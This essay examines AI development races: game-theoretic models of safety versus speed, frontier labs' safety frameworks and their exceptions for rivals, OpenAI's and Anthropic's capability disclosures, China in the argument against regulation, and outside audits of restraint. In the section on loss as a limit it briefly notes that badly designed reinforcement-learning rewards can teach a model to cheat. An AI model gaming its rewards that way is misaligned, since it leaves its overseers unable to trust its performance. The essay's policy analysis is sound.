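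*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the first atomic bomb as an example of this pressure. The physicist Edward Teller feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and privately urged the American government to delay. Calculations showed this was very unlikely, but he and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. The project hurried partly because its leaders did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But Germany surrendered two months before the July 1945 test, so fear of a German bomb explains the project's early haste better than its failure to stop.

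### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this problem. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ. When µ is large, capability matters more than skipping precautions, because dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score.

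In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, and neither knows even its own capability. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would win 0.5 percentage points more often, but 1% of the races it would have won anyway would end in disaster, which would cancel the 0.5-point gain. Neither team gains by cutting safety, so both take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.

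Suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. In equilibrium, a team that chooses safety level s has a chance of winning of x − s, so it maximises s(x − s) by setting s to half of x. A team with a capability of 0.4 takes only 20% of the possible precautions, because taking many more would leave it almost no chance of winning. The more capable team always wins. Its capability is 4/3 on average, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33%.

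If both teams know both capabilities, the team that is behind has nothing to lose and is ready to drop all its precautions. The leader can then maintain only as much safety as its lead allows, so a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3. Averaging over all possible leads gives a 42% risk of disaster.

The table gives the risk for two teams under other assumptions, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

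| Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing, but learning about a rival does not always raise it. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, learning about a rival lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the risk is 60% even if the teams know nothing.

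Armstrong and colleagues did not study false beliefs, but their rule for the leader shows what effect one would have. A leader that knows it is 0.8 ahead runs a 20% risk of disaster. If it wrongly thinks it is only 0.2 ahead, it will still win, but the risk rises to 80%.

In this model, a laggard should try to look weak so that the leader spends more on safety. That makes the leader easier to overtake and a disaster less likely, and if enmity is below 1, the laggard would rather the leader succeeded than caused a disaster. Khrushchev did the opposite when he exaggerated his missile forces. Real AI companies also often boast, because they have to impress investors and customers.

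### How much a small lead matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who write about states, allow for luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, the first state wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

In this formula e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and over 99% if m is 50.

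Two rivals that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, or cut corners to win if they are close. When small leads decide the race, the danger from close rivals outweighs the benefit from distant ones, so public information is riskier than private. When luck plays a larger part, public information is safer. In one example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, the switch between these two outcomes comes at an m of 6. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information is therefore strongest when even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

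Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's experiments, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. Such races seem closer to the AI industry, where several companies train and use powerful models at once.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard will not use a risky technology until it has caught up, but that a wider gap can raise the risk if the rivals are very hostile.

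There is little historical evidence for these models. Emery-Xu and colleagues count the missile gap as a case where secrecy and a large apparent gap led the United States to take risks. But the main danger in that case was an arms build-up, whereas their model is about accidents with a new technology.

Which result applies to AI companies depends on how decisive they think their race is. A small lead matters little in ordinary business, where several developers earn billions of dollars and the best model is soon surpassed. But if a company expects its next model to take over AI research, a two-month lead may look like enough to win permanently. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people who expect fast progress probably also believe the race is decisive. News that a rival is close could therefore be fairly harmless to a company that expects slow progress and dangerous to one that expects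 explosive progress. Both theoretical models also assume that public information is true, which a company cannot take for granted when the information comes from a competitor.

### Safety rules with an exception for rivals

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take once a model becomes dangerous enough. In 2025 the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed weaker precautions if competitors were less careful.

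| Framework | What a rival would have to do | What the company promised in return |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | To confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the rival |
| **Anthropic, May 2025** | Reach a dangerous level of ability, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
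| **Google DeepMind, February 2025** | Fail to adopt similar protections | Nothing specific |

OpenAI's condition was the easiest to check, because outsiders can test a system once a rival has released it. Anthropic's could apply to a model that a rival had not finished, so the company might have had to rely on rumours or its own forecasts. None of the three clauses required an outside body to confirm the claim about the rival, so a company could have judged the evidence itself, when commercial pressure would have given it a reason to believe the claim.

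In 2026 Anthropic made a broader promise to slow down, but at first only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches. *Same Song, New Ticker* predicted that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would refuse. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced steps that did not depend on anyone else. The company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

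Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic's prospectus provides a partial check. In October, before it sold shares to the public, the company told investors in the prospectus that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so it is riskier than a false statement in an essay. The 14-day rule is harder to check because it exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

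Amodei also hopes to change competitors' behaviour by example, which he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that mattered little to them. Competitors would then overestimate how much caution helps with hiring, and so become more careful, though thezvi also notes that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

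### Announcing a product to keep others out

Software companies have long announced products well before they could deliver them, and critics call such products vaporware. In a 2001 study of late software products, Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao concluded that some firms had announced them early to discourage competitors. David Dranove and Neil Gandal found that the early announcement of DIVX, a rival to the DVD that soon failed, slowed customers' adoption of DVDs for a time.

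An early announcement can deter a company that has not yet spent much and expects to earn little from coming second. It is less likely to deter an AI developer that has already bought its chips and can sell a model slightly worse than its rival's. Such a developer may speed up instead, as the United States did when Khrushchev boasted about missiles.

A company's announcement about its unreleased models may also be true. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published results for three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. By its own measurements, the November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, its best released model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Competitors could not test any of the three. If Anthropic releases the models, competitors will be able to check its claims, and a company that expects this has some reason to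 be accurate. But competitors may already have changed their plans by then.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

Anthropic was responding to OpenAI, which had published a similar record on 22 November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI measured the losses on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data.

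GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve important open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next piece of text a typical probability of 37% (e^−0.99), and the later model gave it 47%.

Pachocki accepted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he published them because he wanted developers to agree on limits. Under these limits, no company would train a model below a certain loss until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* pointed out that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

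Outsiders can check very little of this record. They can verify the mathematical proofs but not the loss of the model that found them. They do not have the test code and cannot confirm that all of it was kept out of the training data. Training on any of it would lower the loss without making a model more capable. Thezvi reports two further doubts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. There is little test code, and GPT-4o divides text into pieces differently from GPT-4, which may affect the comparison.

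Microsoft provided the best outside evidence. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own MAI-2 model on the same code and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are comparable because the two companies divide text in the same way. The result shows that another developer can use the test, but it does not confirm the scores OpenAI reported for its own models.

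METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, analysed the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the published figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The calculation excluded OpenAI's unreleased model.

A competitor would want to know whether the faster trend will last. At the new rate, a model with a loss of 0.76 would have a successor at 0.70 in under five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, so a competitor would likely have much less time to prepare if the faster trend continues.

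We can't tell from METR's arithmetic which rate to expect. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the sudden drop came partly from this accumulated research, and a competitor that took it for a permanent change would overreact. OpenAI's explanation is fairly similar. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computers, and a smaller part to automation. But he adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models, which could keep the faster trend going.

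The disclosure put pressure on other companies to publish too. Critics said Anthropic's silence was hard to defend once OpenAI had shown that a company could release such figures. Thezvi thought securities law might keep Anthropic quiet until 14 December because it had just sold shares to the public, but Anthropic published on 4 December.

### Why loss makes a poor limit

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not capture reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

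| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the much more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies under such a limit would rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Like Pachocki, he had a commercial interest in the choice of measure, but anyone can see the problem by comparing o1 with GPT-4o.

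IT之家 also reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far less. A treaty that banned only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have allowed those models, no matter how accurately inspectors counted chips. The figure comes from Anthropic, and competitors who believe it may conclude that they need fewer chips than they thought to catch up.

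### China in the argument against regulation

American companies and politicians often justify speed by pointing to a more distant competitor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

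In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz of Wired reported that a group called Build American AI was paying social-media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China. The group has links to Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Marketing agencies offered influencers about $5,000 for a TikTok video. In one sample script, the speaker had just learned that if China won the AI race, it might obtain her children's personal data and take American jobs. Some influencers did not tell viewers who was paying them.

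These details come from a summary of Lorenz's report in People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*. People's Daily is the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, so it has its own reason to portray American worries about China as manufactured. The article also uses the campaign to cast doubt on American intelligence assessments. But payment explains only how a claim spread, and the claim can still be true.

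There is good evidence that China is a serious competitor. American intelligence agencies wrote in 2026 that it aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers only six or seven months behind. A company would be making a mistake if it ignored competitors this close, and people who worry about an authoritarian government leading in AI can see why a lead matters without hearing it from lobbyists.

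Critics object mainly to inferring a race for dominance from strong competition. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race is dangerous even when nobody is racing, because it can make cutting corners seem necessary and can start the race it describes. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Their view is compatible with the evidence for a strong Chinese industry, since a country can build excellent commercial models without staking everything on superintelligence. But it is a judgment about intentions, which could change without outsiders noticing.

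The argument against regulation also depends on China keeping its pace if the United States slows down. ChinaTalk doubts this because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. It estimates that without American models and methods to follow, Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, this would delay Chinese developers by six months too if they depended completely on those models, and the gap between released models would stay at about six and a half months. If they didn't depend on those models at all, the gap would shrink to about two weeks. The true effect is probably between the two. ChinaTalk expects direct limits on computing power or automated research to reduce the US lead more than a release delay would, though probably not eliminate it.

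### Could auditors make restraint checkable?

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could have missed the acceleration. So auditors can learn things that competitors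 cannot learn from outside.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that Anthropic had removed evidence. It admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal, in a passage that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. Competing AI companies face the same trade-off between transparency and security as rival armies.

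The trade-off is milder if auditors report on restraint instead of capability. An auditor could confirm that a company had started a training run in January, or had not used a new model for capability research for 14 days, without revealing how the model works. The company already has the computer records that would prove this. An auditor could also check a published loss by running the test. IT之家 reports that Kaplan favours both outside auditors who work inside the companies and tests of finished models.

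Armstrong and colleagues' model helps explain why verifying precautions would be valuable. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes only 30% of the possible precautions, because it expects the laggard to take none. If auditors could guarantee that both took full precautions, the leader would still win and the risk of disaster would fall from 70% to zero. The laggard would be no worse off, since it loses either way. News about capabilities alone doesn't assure the leader that the laggard will take precautions, and it may make the leader less careful if it shows that the rivals are close.

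No auditor could give a guarantee that strong. A company might train a model in a data centre the auditors did not know about, or describe capability research as safety research. It also chooses and pays its auditor, who may hesitate to criticise it for fear of losing a client. Competitors would have more reason to believe the results if all six companies had to meet the same standard, give auditors the same access, and let them publish any refusal, as METR could at Anthropic.

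The six companies are all American. If the audits work, OpenAI and Anthropic may each no longer need to guess whether the other is keeping its promises, but both could still cite Chinese companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot as a reason to hurry.
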